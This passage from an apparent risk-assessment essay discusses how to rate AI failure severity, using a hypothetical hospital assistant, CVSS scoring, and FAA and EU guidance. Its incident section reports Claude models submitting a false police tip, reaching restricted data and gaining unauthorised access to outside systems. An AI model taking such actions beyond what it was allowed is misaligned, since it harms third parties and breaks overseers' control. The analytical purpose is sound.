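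The tool is more likely to lead to a death if a student uses it on a hospital placement to check a real patient's dose. The school never intended this use and may have told students not to do it. If the assessor counts it, the worst plausible outcome rises from a failed exam to a death.

### Intended use, foreseeable misuse, or anything the model can do

The narrowest view is that an assessor should rate only the use the developer or deployer intended. This is more practical, because the school can test how the tool writes practice cases but can't test everything a student might think of. It is also fairer in some ways, since a school that forbids a use and makes it difficult has arguably met its responsibility. And if assessors had to consider every possible reader of a text tool's output, they would put nearly all such tools in the top severity class.

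The organisation with the most to gain from a low severity rating usually writes the description of the intended use. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem by defining a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as the instructions and technical documents. A company that advertises a chatbot to patients therefore can't easily rely on a line in the manual that limits it to doctors.

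The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. The student on placement fits this definition well. So does a records system that copies the assistant's draft into a prescription before a pharmacist has read it, even though no person has misused anything in the ordinary sense.

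Providers of "high-risk" systems will have to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The definitions of these terms have applied since 2 February 2025, but the duty starts later. For a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, the European Parliament and the member states have agreed to move the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, they have agreed to move it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A tool that drafts discharge summaries may not legally be high-risk, but a hospital can still use the definitions.

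"Foreseeable" still needs some interpretation. An assessor could ask whether the misuse would save someone time, whether people have done the same with similar tools, and whether it could be done without obstacles. Misuse by a tired student who already has the tool open on a phone meets all three criteria, while a student rewriting the tool's software to prescribe for strangers meets none.

An earlier question was whether the hospital's context includes a relative who borrows the patient's pills. This is foreseeable, because people do share medicines. Harm to the relative is a consequence of the assistant's failure if its summary gave the wrong dose and the patient took home tablets ten times too strong, but not if the dose was right. Including the relative changes the likelihood a little but doesn't change the severity, because the hospital's worst plausible outcome is already a death. It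 is worth checking whether the answer would change the rating before arguing about scope, because many such arguments don't affect it.

The widest view is that a general-purpose model should be assessed for every use it permits. Its developer sells access to thousands of companies and may never see what they build. If the developer assesses only its own chatbot, and each customer assumes that the developer has checked the model, nobody may have rated the use that causes harm. This is a good argument for requiring developers to assess severe harms, such as help with weapons, across a wide range of uses, as several already do. Separate EU rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

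The argument for counting every possible use is much weaker for the hospital than for the developer. The hospital controls the staff logins, the link to the records system and the pharmacists' rota, but it has no influence over what other customers do with the model. If it had to count every possible use, it would be rating the theoretical maximum instead of a reasonable worst case. Intended use plus foreseeable misuse seems about right for an organisation that deploys one product. The developer needs the wider scope, and should tell customers which uses it hasn't assessed.

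### The case for a tightly specified domain

The best-known case for specifying the context closely is Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving. There, it means the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle.

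Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have been "intractable" to assess because they lack a defined domain, which leaves too many applications and risks to cover. The remedy is to assess the risks of each intended use separately. Even when two applications share a hazard, such as a wrong dose, its source and consequences may differ.

Hardware parts wear out more or less at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate and use it anywhere the conditions are similar. Software fails systematically: the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. Khlaaf therefore considers FMEA and similar hardware methods unsuitable for AI, and recommends assessing the whole system along the lines of MIL-STD-882E. This objection to FMEA may be too broad, since hospitals use it for processes as well as parts, but the way software fails explains why the conditions need so much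 attention. If the assistant misreads doses written in micrograms, its error rate on a ward that rarely uses them does not predict its error rate on a ward that uses them all day.

Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings, which a hospital could fill in like this:

- **Application:** drafting discharge summaries, which belongs to human health.
- **Users and other people involved:** the doctors who request drafts, the pharmacists who check them, and the patients they describe.
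- **Vector**, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise: here the patient's record, the model and the screen that shows the draft.
- **Protected characteristics**, such as age, disability, language and race.
- **Assets**, such as patient data, money and staff.

Assessors have to consider every heading, including those that don't look risky at first, and how the headings interact. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier is trained on data that under-represents some groups. Considering health, the end user and race together reveals that the system may miss cancers on darker skin, a hazard Khlaaf rates as critical and probable. Assessors could easily overlook it if they looked only at average accuracy. In the hospital, the same exercise might identify patients who can't read English and so can't notice that their instructions look odd.

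### Contexts that are too convenient

One objection to defining the deployment context narrowly is that the definition is easy to abuse. An assessor under pressure can make almost any system look safe by describing a context with trained users, quiet shifts and a reviewer who reads every word. The system then gets a low severity rating and is used somewhere else. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to describe how a process should run.

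Khlaaf warns that a "human in the loop" can shift responsibility and make a system look safer than it is, and that vague descriptions of that person's role obscure the risk. Khlaaf also wants the description of the domain to help people work out how a system might leave it, so a good description would include the domain's limits and what lies just outside them.

One way to limit the abuse is to ask what makes each statement in the context true:

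| Statement in the hospital's entry | What makes it true | Can it exclude an outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't order drugs | The ordering system gives it no account | Yes, if someone has tested it |
| A pharmacist checks every draft | A staff rule and a rota | No, because people break rules and rotas have gaps |
| Only hospital staff use the assistant | A login | Mostly, although staff may share passwords |
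| Staff use it only for discharge summaries | A sentence in the training slides | No |

The last row probably deserves most of the attention. Doctors will sometimes type a question about a child's dose into a blank text box, and no pharmacist will see the reply because there is no draft to review. The deployment context should include that use until the software prevents it, regardless of what the slides recommend.

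### How CVSS separates the two ratings

In computer security, a partial answer to the dispute is to publish one score for everybody and let each organisation adjust it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, owned by the US non-profit FIRST, does this with a Base Score. The Base Score describes properties of the flaw that stay constant over time and assumes the "reasonable worst-case impact across different deployed environments", according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. Threat metrics then adjust the score for what attackers are doing, and Environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's circumstances.

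Version 4.0 finds its scores through a lookup table, but version 3.1 uses a formula that one can work by hand. Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet change the table of safe doses that the assistant consults. It doesn't reveal any data or shut anything down. For a flaw of this kind, which affects only the correctness of data, the formula is:

$\text{score} = 6.42 \times I \times R + 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$

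Here $I$ is the attack's effect on the correctness of the data, which is 0.56 if the effect is high. $R$ is how much correct data matters to the organisation, with values of 0.5 for low, 1 for medium and 1.5 for high. The other four terms measure how easy the attack is. $V$ is 0.85 if an attacker can reach the system over the internet and 0.62 if they can reach it only from a neighbouring network. $C$ is 0.77 for a simple attack, $P$ is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, and $U$ is 0.85 if nobody else has to do anything.

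The Base Score leaves $R$ at 1. The first part comes to 3.60 and the second to 3.89, and FIRST's rule is to round the total up to one decimal place, which gives 7.5. Each organisation can then enter its own circumstances:

| Setting | Importance of correct data | Reachable from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Score | medium, by default | the internet | 7.5 |
| Hospital | high | the internet | 9.3 |
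| Hospital with the table on an internal network | high | a neighbouring network | 8.3 |
| Pharmacy school | low | the internet | 5.7 |

Analysts who treat everything above 7.0 as urgent would rush to fix the school's copy if they looked only at the Base Score, but could leave it for later if they used the school's own score. The hospital's score is higher than the Base Score, which is odd if the Base Score is supposed to be a worst case. Version 4.0 mostly fixes this by assuming that correct data is highly important unless the organisation enters something else. It also lets an organisation record that a flaw could injure people, which can still raise the score.

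Many organisations never make the adjustment. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, publishes assessments of the Base metrics and leaves users to assess the Environmental ones with a calculator it provides. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, the group at FIRST that maintains CVSS, "strongly recommends" adding the other metrics and explains how to do so gradually. A published worst case will probably become the local rating wherever nobody has time to change it.

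FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the string of choices behind it, so that readers can see how the score was reached. AI assessors could adopt this rule with almost no effort. The hospital's short written entry already lists its assumptions in much the same way, so the school could see at once that the rating of "death" depends on having patients.

### Attempts to adapt CVSS to AI

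OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has developed a scoring system for AI agents that adjusts a CVSS score for features such as autonomy, memory and tool use. Including affordances improves the score, because a flaw in an agent that can move money is worse than the same flaw in one that can only write text.

Some evidence suggests that CVSS itself transfers poorly to attacks on language models. Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, had three language models score 56 published attacks with CVSS and other established systems. The scores hardly varied between attacks, and factors that depend on context were among the least informative. Human raters who knew a particular deployment might have found more differences, so the result is stronger evidence against scoring attacks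 without a deployment in mind than against environmental scores.

Khlaaf's more basic objection is that security scoring rates weaknesses through which an attacker can harm a system, whereas safety assessment is about the harm a system does to the people around it. Khlaaf also considers the scores subjective. The wrong-dose example supports the point about attackers, because no attacker is involved when the assistant writes 10 milligrams instead of 1, and the CVSS formula has no sensible entry for that failure. Safety assessors can still adopt the practice of keeping a general rating and a local one side by side.

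### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Two recent cases allow a rough check on how well organisations anticipate the deployment context. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models doing things on real websites that they should not have done. The models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a restriction or a fee, and got around limits on their access to web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact "minimal" and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

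Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up tip through a form meant for the police, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that they had never received it.

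The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude could therefore still submit other forms on any page of the public web. This made a false report to the police or another emergency service a foreseeable kind of failure, even though nobody could have guessed which page it would involve. The worst plausible outcome would have been detectives spending time on an invented witness or questioning an innocent person.

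The case is weaker evidence about how often such things happen, because a single false tip can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many pages Claude visited. It also doesn't show that Claude intended to deceive. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude was apparently just producing example content, though the company says further analysis may change that view. The case is also poor evidence that the harm would always be small, because the tip ended up as spam without any Anthropic safeguard causing it.

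The earlier incidents involved a different mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against cyber attacks that Anthropic puts on released versions.

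An assessor relying on the test's description would have excluded harm to outsiders because the context ruled it out, and that reasoning would have been correct if the description had been true. The hospital's entry relies on a similar statement, that the assistant can't order drugs. Somebody should try to place an order through the assistant before anyone uses that statement to exclude death as a possible outcome.

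Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as these four. The first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review. In most of the rest, Claude probably had no way to reach anyone outside, so the 481 million transcripts should not all be counted as opportunities for failure. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, which suggests a problem with a particular set-up more than a risk spread evenly over all tests.

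### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. US agencies blame a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance says the months-long campaign included fake job interviews, malicious software and "compromised internal AI tooling", according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the AI tool was Binance's own.

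Suppose a company rates the severity of failures in an AI tool that its engineers use every day. If the assessor considers only the intended task, the worst plausible outcome may be faulty code and a few lost days. But the tool is used among staff who can access the systems that move customers' money, so the deployment context allows a far larger loss than the task does. The people who would cause that loss aren't users, and it is debatable whether a definition of "misuse" based on ordinary human behaviour covers them.

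Attacks were certainly foreseeable. Binance said publicly that it had stopped 57 North Korean break-in attempts during 2026, more than one a week. Given that record, an assessor should count a hijacked tool as part of the deployment context, regardless of the legal wording.

Entering $6.34 billion as the harm done by one AI tool would overstate that harm. Binance's chief executive denied that the theft came from "one mistake or one breach", and the thieves also took over employees' devices and used stolen credentials. They might have succeeded without the AI tool, and nothing in Binance's account of the theft suggests that a model malfunctioned. The total also includes about $2.85 billion that Binance and other platforms froze. A fair entry for a similar company would list theft of customers' funds as the worst plausible outcome, with a likelihood that accounts for the other failures the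 theft would require.

### When to rate again

Most organisations would think to reassess a system after giving it a new tool or model, but changes in its surroundings are easier to miss because other people make them. If the hospital's records team starts sending discharge summaries straight to high-street pharmacies, a wrong dose may reach a patient without the patient's own doctor seeing it. The assistant itself has not changed, and the team that rated it may not hear about the new connection for months. The records team's checklist for new connections should therefore include telling the assessors.

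Users can also change what a system is for. A hospital that deployed one for discharge summaries could check for other uses by reading a random sample of requests every few months. If it finds none in 299 requests, it can be 95% confident that other uses make up less than 1% of the total. If it finds several questions about children's doses, that use has become part of the context and needs its own severity rating.

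An improved safeguard is also a reason to repeat the rating, as Khlaaf recommends. The new rating may be lower, but the improvement can also bring in new users. A hospital that adds the dose limit may decide the assistant is safe enough to open to patients.

If a stated fact about the context turns out to be false, the severity should be rated again immediately, even if nobody has come to harm. This only works if someone is checking those facts. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic didn't find the false tip until 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In 72 days, the hospital's assistant would write about 394,000 summaries.

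## How unlikely an outcome may be and still count

Assessors who agree on the deployment context can still disagree about how severe a wrong dose is. In the hypothetical hospital, they would rate the severity as death if they count a one-in-a-hundred outcome as plausible, and as lasting injury if they don't.

Assessors usually use one of three tests to decide whether an outcome is likely enough to count. Some rely on a word such as "credible", some set a numerical cut-off, and some ask whether anyone can describe a causal path from the failure to the harm.

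### Words, numbers and causal paths

A verbal test is the easiest to use because it needs no data. *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives*, guidance for European air traffic systems, defines an outcome as credible if it is "not unreasonable" to expect the necessary combination of extreme conditions within the system's operational lifetime. The guidance says that no universal rules exist for drawing this boundary and that the judgement is partly subjective. "Realistic" and "reasonable" were considered as alternatives to "credible", which was kept because people were already using it.

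If the standard is a word such as "credible", people can't check whether it was applied correctly. A manager who wants a lower rating can call a possible death "not credible", and a colleague who disagrees can't point to a mistake. A numerical cut-off, such as excluding any outcome with less than a 1% chance, makes the disagreement easier to settle. But someone has to estimate the probability, and people know least about rare outcomes, which are the ones the cut-off is used to sort.

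A team can also avoid a cut-off by splitting an outcome into more specific ones. Suppose blood thinners, insulin and strong painkillers each account for a third of the deaths. If the team lists them as three outcomes, each has a chance of about 0.33% per error, so all three fall below a 1% cut-off although just as many patients die. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) similarly warns its safety teams that splitting a hazard unnecessarily can turn a few high risks into many low ones. The hospital should apply its cut-off to the chance that an error kills a patient, whichever drug is involved.

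A causal path lists the steps between the failure and the harm, like the earlier one from a wrong dose to a fatal bleed, so anyone can challenge a particular step. OpenAI's criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely include a test of this kind. The European guidance sensibly adds that assessors generally don't have to assume that several unrelated failures happen at once, unless they find the combination probable.

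But a causal path shows only that an outcome is possible. Someone could trace a path even from one wrong dose to the closure of the hospital. A team may also overlook some paths. It therefore seems best to combine the tests. A causal path is a good reason to list an outcome, unless there is evidence that its probability is low.

### What the FAA counts as credible

The FAA, which regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, used to define an effect as something that had already happened or a "credible predicted outcome" (FAA, 2017). Its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) replaced "credible" with a numerical threshold, so teams don't have to consider an effect if its probability is below $10^{-11}$, or 1 in 100 billion.

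The policy's likelihood scale is per flight hour. At 10 million flight hours a year, the figure the FAA uses for its conversions, the cut-off is one event in 10,000 years. If the hospital applied the same cut-off per summary, it would be one event in 50,000 years. A death every five years is 10,000 times more frequent than that, so it couldn't be ignored. The repeated error that kills hundreds of patients, which was given an invented chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, would fall just below the cut-off.

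However, the FAA doesn't let teams that rely largely on judgement assign a likelihood below the "improbable" class, which ends at 1 in 10 billion. That is ten times the cut-off, so judgement alone can't remove an outcome. The hospital's 1 in 100,000 is a guess, and the mass accident would stay on the list. Assessors of AI could usefully copy this rule even with a much higher cut-off, because most of their estimates for rare harms are judgements too.

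The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) still uses the word "credible" for air traffic control. It defines a credible effect as one that is reasonable to expect under the stated conditions and within 30 years, the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. Safety teams check the history of similar changes and any data they have, and work out how many controls would have to fail before an accident could happen.

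This test probably excludes far more than the general policy does. At 10 million flight hours a year, an event that happens once in 30 years has a chance of about 1 in 300 million per hour, which is more than 300 times the numerical cut-off. The comparison is rough because "reasonable to expect" may cover events with less than a 50% chance of happening in 30 years.

In both documents, the FAA asks teams to rate the severity of each effect and then estimate its likelihood, rather than rate only the worst credible outcome. Under the current policy, a hazard gets the highest risk level that any of its effects reaches. The FAA explains in the manual that the worst credible effect is often very unlikely, so a milder and more frequent one may carry more risk and need a different remedy.

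The European guidance includes a formula that makes the same point. An organisation decides how often it can accept each outcome, then calculates how often it can accept the failure:

$F_{\max} = \min_n \left( \dfrac{T_n}{P_n} \right)$

Here $T_n$ is the highest acceptable frequency of outcome $n$, and $P_n$ is the chance that the failure leads to it. Suppose the hospital sets its limits at 0.2 deaths, 0.5 lasting injuries and 3 temporary injuries a year. For errors that reach patients, the calculation is:

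| Outcome | Limit per year | Chance per error | Errors allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary injury | 3 | 14% | 21 |
| Lasting injury | 0.5 | 5% | 10 |
| Death | 0.2 | 1% | 20 |

The smallest figure applies, so the hospital can accept only 10 errors a year. It now has 20, which is too many even though its deaths are within the limit. In *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives*, the "worst credible case" is the effect that contributes most to the risk, which here is lasting injury, not death. An assessor who borrows the phrase from aviation should therefore check which meaning it has in the source.

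### The failure, the harm and its severity

A likelihood rating can go wrong because three probabilities are easy to confuse: that the failure occurs, that it leads to harm, and that the harm reaches a given severity. ISO 14971 bases risk on the "probability of occurrence of harm", in the definition that Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* quotes. For a death in the hospital, the three probabilities multiply as follows:

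$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{harm})$

$= 0.0001 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.0000001$

Splitting the 2% into the pharmacists' check and the patient's luck gives this chain:

| Event | Chance, given the previous event | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a wrong dose | 1 in 10,000 summaries | 200 |
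| The wrong dose reaches a patient | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| It injures the patient | 1 in 5 | 4 |
| The injury is fatal | 1 in 20 | 0.2 |

An annex to ISO 14971 divides the chain after the second row. According to *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a forum discussion among regulatory specialists, $P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and $P_2$ is the probability that the situation leads to harm. The hazardous situation here is a patient at home with the wrong instructions, so $P_1$ is 1 in 100,000 per summary. $P_2$ depends on which harm the assessor means, so the assessor has to name the harm before entering a probability. $P_2$ is 20% for any injury, 6% for a lasting injury or worse, and 1% for death.

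Dan O'Leary, whom Bills (2023) quotes in the same discussion, calls the division "pedagogical and not practical" and notes that the annex creates no requirements. His complaint is fair if a manufacturer knows only how many patients its device has injured, because it would have to invent an estimate for each part. But the hospital can get separate evidence for each part, from its own error counts and from what doctors know about overdoses.

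A common mistake in risk matrices is to stop partway down the table and pair the severity of the final outcome with the frequency of an earlier step. If a team enters "death" for severity and 20 cases a year for likelihood, its matrix implies 20 deaths a year instead of 0.2.

The mistaken method exaggerates some failures more than others, so it can change their order of priority. Suppose the assistant also tells five patients a year to stop taking a drug that prevents clots after heart surgery, and one in ten of them dies. The mistaken method compares 20 cases of the wrong dose with 5 of this error, so the wrong dose looks four times as bad. But this error kills more than twice as many people, an average of 0.5 a year compared with 0.2 for the wrong dose. The FAA guards against this mistake by defining likelihood as the chance that the hazard occurs and has an effect of a particular severity.

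### Where the cut-off falls in the hospital

The cut-off decides the hospital's severity rating much as the chosen percentage decided its value at risk. Among errors that reach patients, the rating depends on how many of the worst cases the assessor sets aside:

| Share of cases set aside | Percentile | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 50th (the median) | No injury |
| Worst 10% | 90th | Temporary injury |
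| Worst 5% | 95th | Lasting injury |
| Worst 0.5% | 99.5th | Death |

An assessor who excludes the most severe 5% of outcomes and one who excludes the most severe 0.5% could both reasonably say that they have excluded only extremes. Yet from the same data, the first would report a lasting injury as the worst case and the second would report a death.

The exact cut-off often doesn't matter. In the hospital's case, any cut-off above 1% and below 6% gives a rating of lasting injury. If the cut-off is 1%, the hospital can't measure the share of fatal errors precisely enough to settle the rating. It would need about 10,000 errors, or 500 years of data, to estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. A team whose estimate falls this close to its cut-off should report both ratings or choose the worse one.

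A percentage also means little until the assessor says what it is a percentage of. The chance of a death in the hospital could be any of these:

| Unit | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|
| One summary | 1 in 10 million |
| One wrong dose that the assistant writes | 1 in 1,000 |
| One wrong dose that reaches a patient | 1 in 100 |
| One year | 18% |
| Ten years | 87% |

With a 1% cut-off, death is far too unlikely to count in the first row but easily counts in the last. A period of time is usually the best unit for deciding what to prepare for, because the hospital has to deal with the results of every summary. The UK register also uses fixed periods. For an AI system, the natural period is how long the organisation expects to keep using it, although frequent updates may make that hard to predict.

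A cut-off over time makes severity depend on the amount of use. A clinic that writes 2,000 summaries a year with the same assistant has only a 0.2% chance of a death in ten years. With a 1% cut-off, it would rate the wrong dose as less severe than the hospital does, even though an overdose is just as dangerous there. That may be acceptable for the clinic's own planning, but a developer that supplies thousands of clinics shouldn't copy the clinic's rating.

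### Whether safeguards count

The FAA's 2024 guidance lets teams take existing safeguards into account only if they have objective evidence that those safeguards exist. In air traffic control, a safeguard must also be part of the working system and have proved effective, so planned improvements don't count. By this standard, the hospital can count its pharmacists' review if it has measured the 90% catch rate, but not the software block on high doses, which it hasn't installed yet.

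Suppose the hospital does install the block, which stops 80% of wrong doses, and the pharmacists still catch 90% of the rest. If 1% of the errors that reach patients remain fatal, the results are:

| Safeguards | Errors that reach patients a year | Expected deaths a year | Chance of a death in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| Both working | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Only the software block has failed | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
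| Only the pharmacists' review has failed | 40 | 0.4 | 33% |

The worst outcome is the same in every row, so these safeguards belong in the likelihood rating. The two rows with a single failure are worth keeping because they show which safeguard the hospital depends on most. Deaths rise tenfold if the pharmacists stop checking and fivefold if the block fails.

A team counts a safeguard twice if the team lowers both the likelihood and severity ratings for the same reason. With the earlier harm scores, 200 unchecked wrong doses would cause 328 points of harm a year. The pharmacists stop nine in ten, which leaves 32.8 points. But someone may also argue that a wrong dose can't be very serious because "a pharmacist would catch it", and reduce the average severity from 1.64 to 0.164. The 20 errors that the pharmacists miss would then total only 3.28 points, as if the pharmacists caught 99 errors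 in 100.

To avoid this, the team can enter each safeguard at the point where it acts. The FAA distinguishes preventive controls, which stop a hazard from developing into an event, from mitigating controls, which limit the damage afterwards. The pharmacists' review is preventive. A next-day phone call that catches half of the fatal overdoses in time would be mitigating, but it would only make death less likely, and death would still be the worst plausible outcome. If the hospital gave patients packs too small to contain a fatal amount, it could fairly lower the severity rating for an overdose.

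A cut-off can bring back the double credit for safeguards without anyone noticing. With both safeguards working, the chance of a death is about 4% a year, so a hospital with a yearly cut-off of 5% would drop death from the list and rate the failure as a lasting injury. The safeguards would then lower both the severity rating and the likelihood. One remedy is to apply the cut-off as if the most important safeguard had failed. The chance of a death is then 33%, so death stays on the list.

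### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with uncertain safeguards in another way. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers who sign the code have to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may change, for example by gaining abilities after the assessment.
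- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the tests didn't bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may not hold, for example because users find a way round them.

The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer has to justify its approach, but it could still formally comply with a margin too small to matter. The chapter applies to providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, not to AI systems built on those models, so it places no duty on the hospital.

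The margin is for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which comes after choosing the outcome to rate, but the same idea works for a probability cut-off. If the hospital sets aside outcomes with less than a 1% chance over ten years, and its estimates could be ten times too low, it should drop an outcome only when the estimate is below 0.1%. If it records the 1% and the factor of ten separately, a later team can reduce the margin when it has better data.

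### Strict and loose cut-offs

A strict cut-off keeps only fairly likely outcomes, while a loose one also keeps rare ones. The best argument for a strict cut-off is that attention and money are limited. If the hospital plans for everything that might happen once in 10,000 years, it may have less time for the missing allergies that harm patients every month. The European guidance is meant to avoid both requirements that cover "extreme" cases and requirements that miss "reasonable" ones. Smaller probability estimates are also less trustworthy. Few assessors could explain why an AI failure has a chance of 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in a million, so a very loose cut-off may in practice admit whatever someone thought of.

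One reason for a loose cut-off is that rare outcomes can still occur when a system is used often. The hospital writes 2 million summaries a year, so one death per 10 million summaries would mean about one death every five years. Another reason is that wrongly dropping an outcome is a worse mistake than wrongly keeping one, because nobody will estimate the likelihood of an outcome that has been dropped. Keeping a negligible outcome only adds a line to a table, and the team will find out that it is negligible when they rate its likelihood.

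That second argument is persuasive where likelihood has its own rating and people use it. It is much weaker where severity alone determines what action is required, for example where every failure in the top class needs a redesign. A loose cut-off would then put most medical errors in the top class and require redesigns for harms that may never happen. Organisations with such rules need a stricter cut-off or, preferably, rules that also depend on likelihood.

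The cut-off can be lower for more severe outcomes. *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives* gives an example, with fictitious numbers, in which a failure with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident still has medium importance, while a failure with the same chance of any milder effect has minor importance. The hospital could similarly count a single death if its chance over ten years is at least 1%, and a hundred deaths if the chance is at least 0.01%. The expected number of deaths is the same at both limits.

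A single death from a wrong dose has an 87% chance, so it easily counts by this rule. The repeated error that kills hundreds has about a 0.01% chance over ten years, which is also high enough to count. That figure is only a guess, so the hospital should keep the repeated error on its list at least until someone has checked the pharmacists' shared reference table for mistakes.

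## Whether to rate one failure or many together

In the invented hospital, a wrong dose that reaches a patient has a 1% chance of being fatal, and a year of such errors has an 18% chance of causing at least one death. Two assessors who use these figures and the same 5% cut-off can choose different worst-case severities if they disagree about what counts as one failure. An assessor who rates a single error would choose lasting injury, and one who rates the whole year's errors would choose death.

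If each of $n$ errors has a chance $q$ of killing the patient, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one death is:

$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$

### A faulty update

Suppose an update makes the assistant misread a common abbreviation. Over three days it writes 150 wrong doses, all with the same mistake. The pharmacists miss half of them instead of the usual one in ten, because the wrong dose would be normal for another kind of patient.

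| What the assessor rates | Errors that reach patients | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| An ordinary year | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| The faulty update, if pharmacists caught 90% | 15 | 0.15 | 14% |
| The faulty update, with half missed | 75 | 0.75 | 53% |

On average, the update does as much harm in three days as ordinary errors do in nearly four years. If such updates happen more than about once every four years, they will kill more patients than ordinary errors do.

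Rating the batch also helps a team think of different safeguards. The pharmacists catch about 25 of these errors a day, up from the usual one every two days. If each pharmacist corrects the draft and moves on, nobody sees the pattern. If the software counts corrections and the hospital returns to the old version after one day, only 25 errors reach patients and the chance of a death falls to 22%. Installing updates on one ward at a time would also reduce the number of errors that reach patients. Neither measure changes what a wrong dose does to one patient, so a team that rates single errors could easily overlook both.

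### When the errors are not independent

The 53% figure comes from assuming that each of the 75 patients has an independent 1% chance of dying. That assumption is doubtful here because the errors are identical. The 1% is an average over many drugs, and a mistake that always affects the same drug may be far more dangerous than average or almost harmless.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the misread abbreviation belongs to a drug whose wrong dose kills 10% of patients, and that otherwise it belongs to a drug that kills nobody. The average is still 1%, but the results are very different:

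| | Separate risks | One shared drug |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of at least one death | 53% | 10% |
| Chance of five or more deaths | 0.1% | 9% |

A shared cause makes it less likely here that anyone dies, but much more likely that several people do. With a 5% cut-off, the worst plausible outcome is two deaths if the risks are separate and seven if they depend on one drug.

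### Why AI systems fail together

*Science of Safe AI*, the workshop report, compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make unsafe choices because of the same fault. Copies of a model share the same faults, whereas bad habits vary from one human driver to another. A shared prompt can also repeat a failure in many places. If every ward uses a template that asks for "the usual dose", a model that misunderstands the phrase will tend to do so in every ward.

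Updates can introduce a fault into every copy almost at once. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a case from ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The UK government has since drawn on lessons from that outage in adding "digital resilience failure" to its risk register.

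Different organisations can also fail together if they choose the same model, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker but leave everyone worse off overall than independent evaluators who are individually less consistent.

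Reviewers can also all miss the same kind of error, as the pharmacists do with the misread abbreviation. Replacing them with a second AI model might not help if that model was trained on much of the same text.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using different models solves the problem. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

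| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose answer key is wrong, since good models will agree on the right answer to them.

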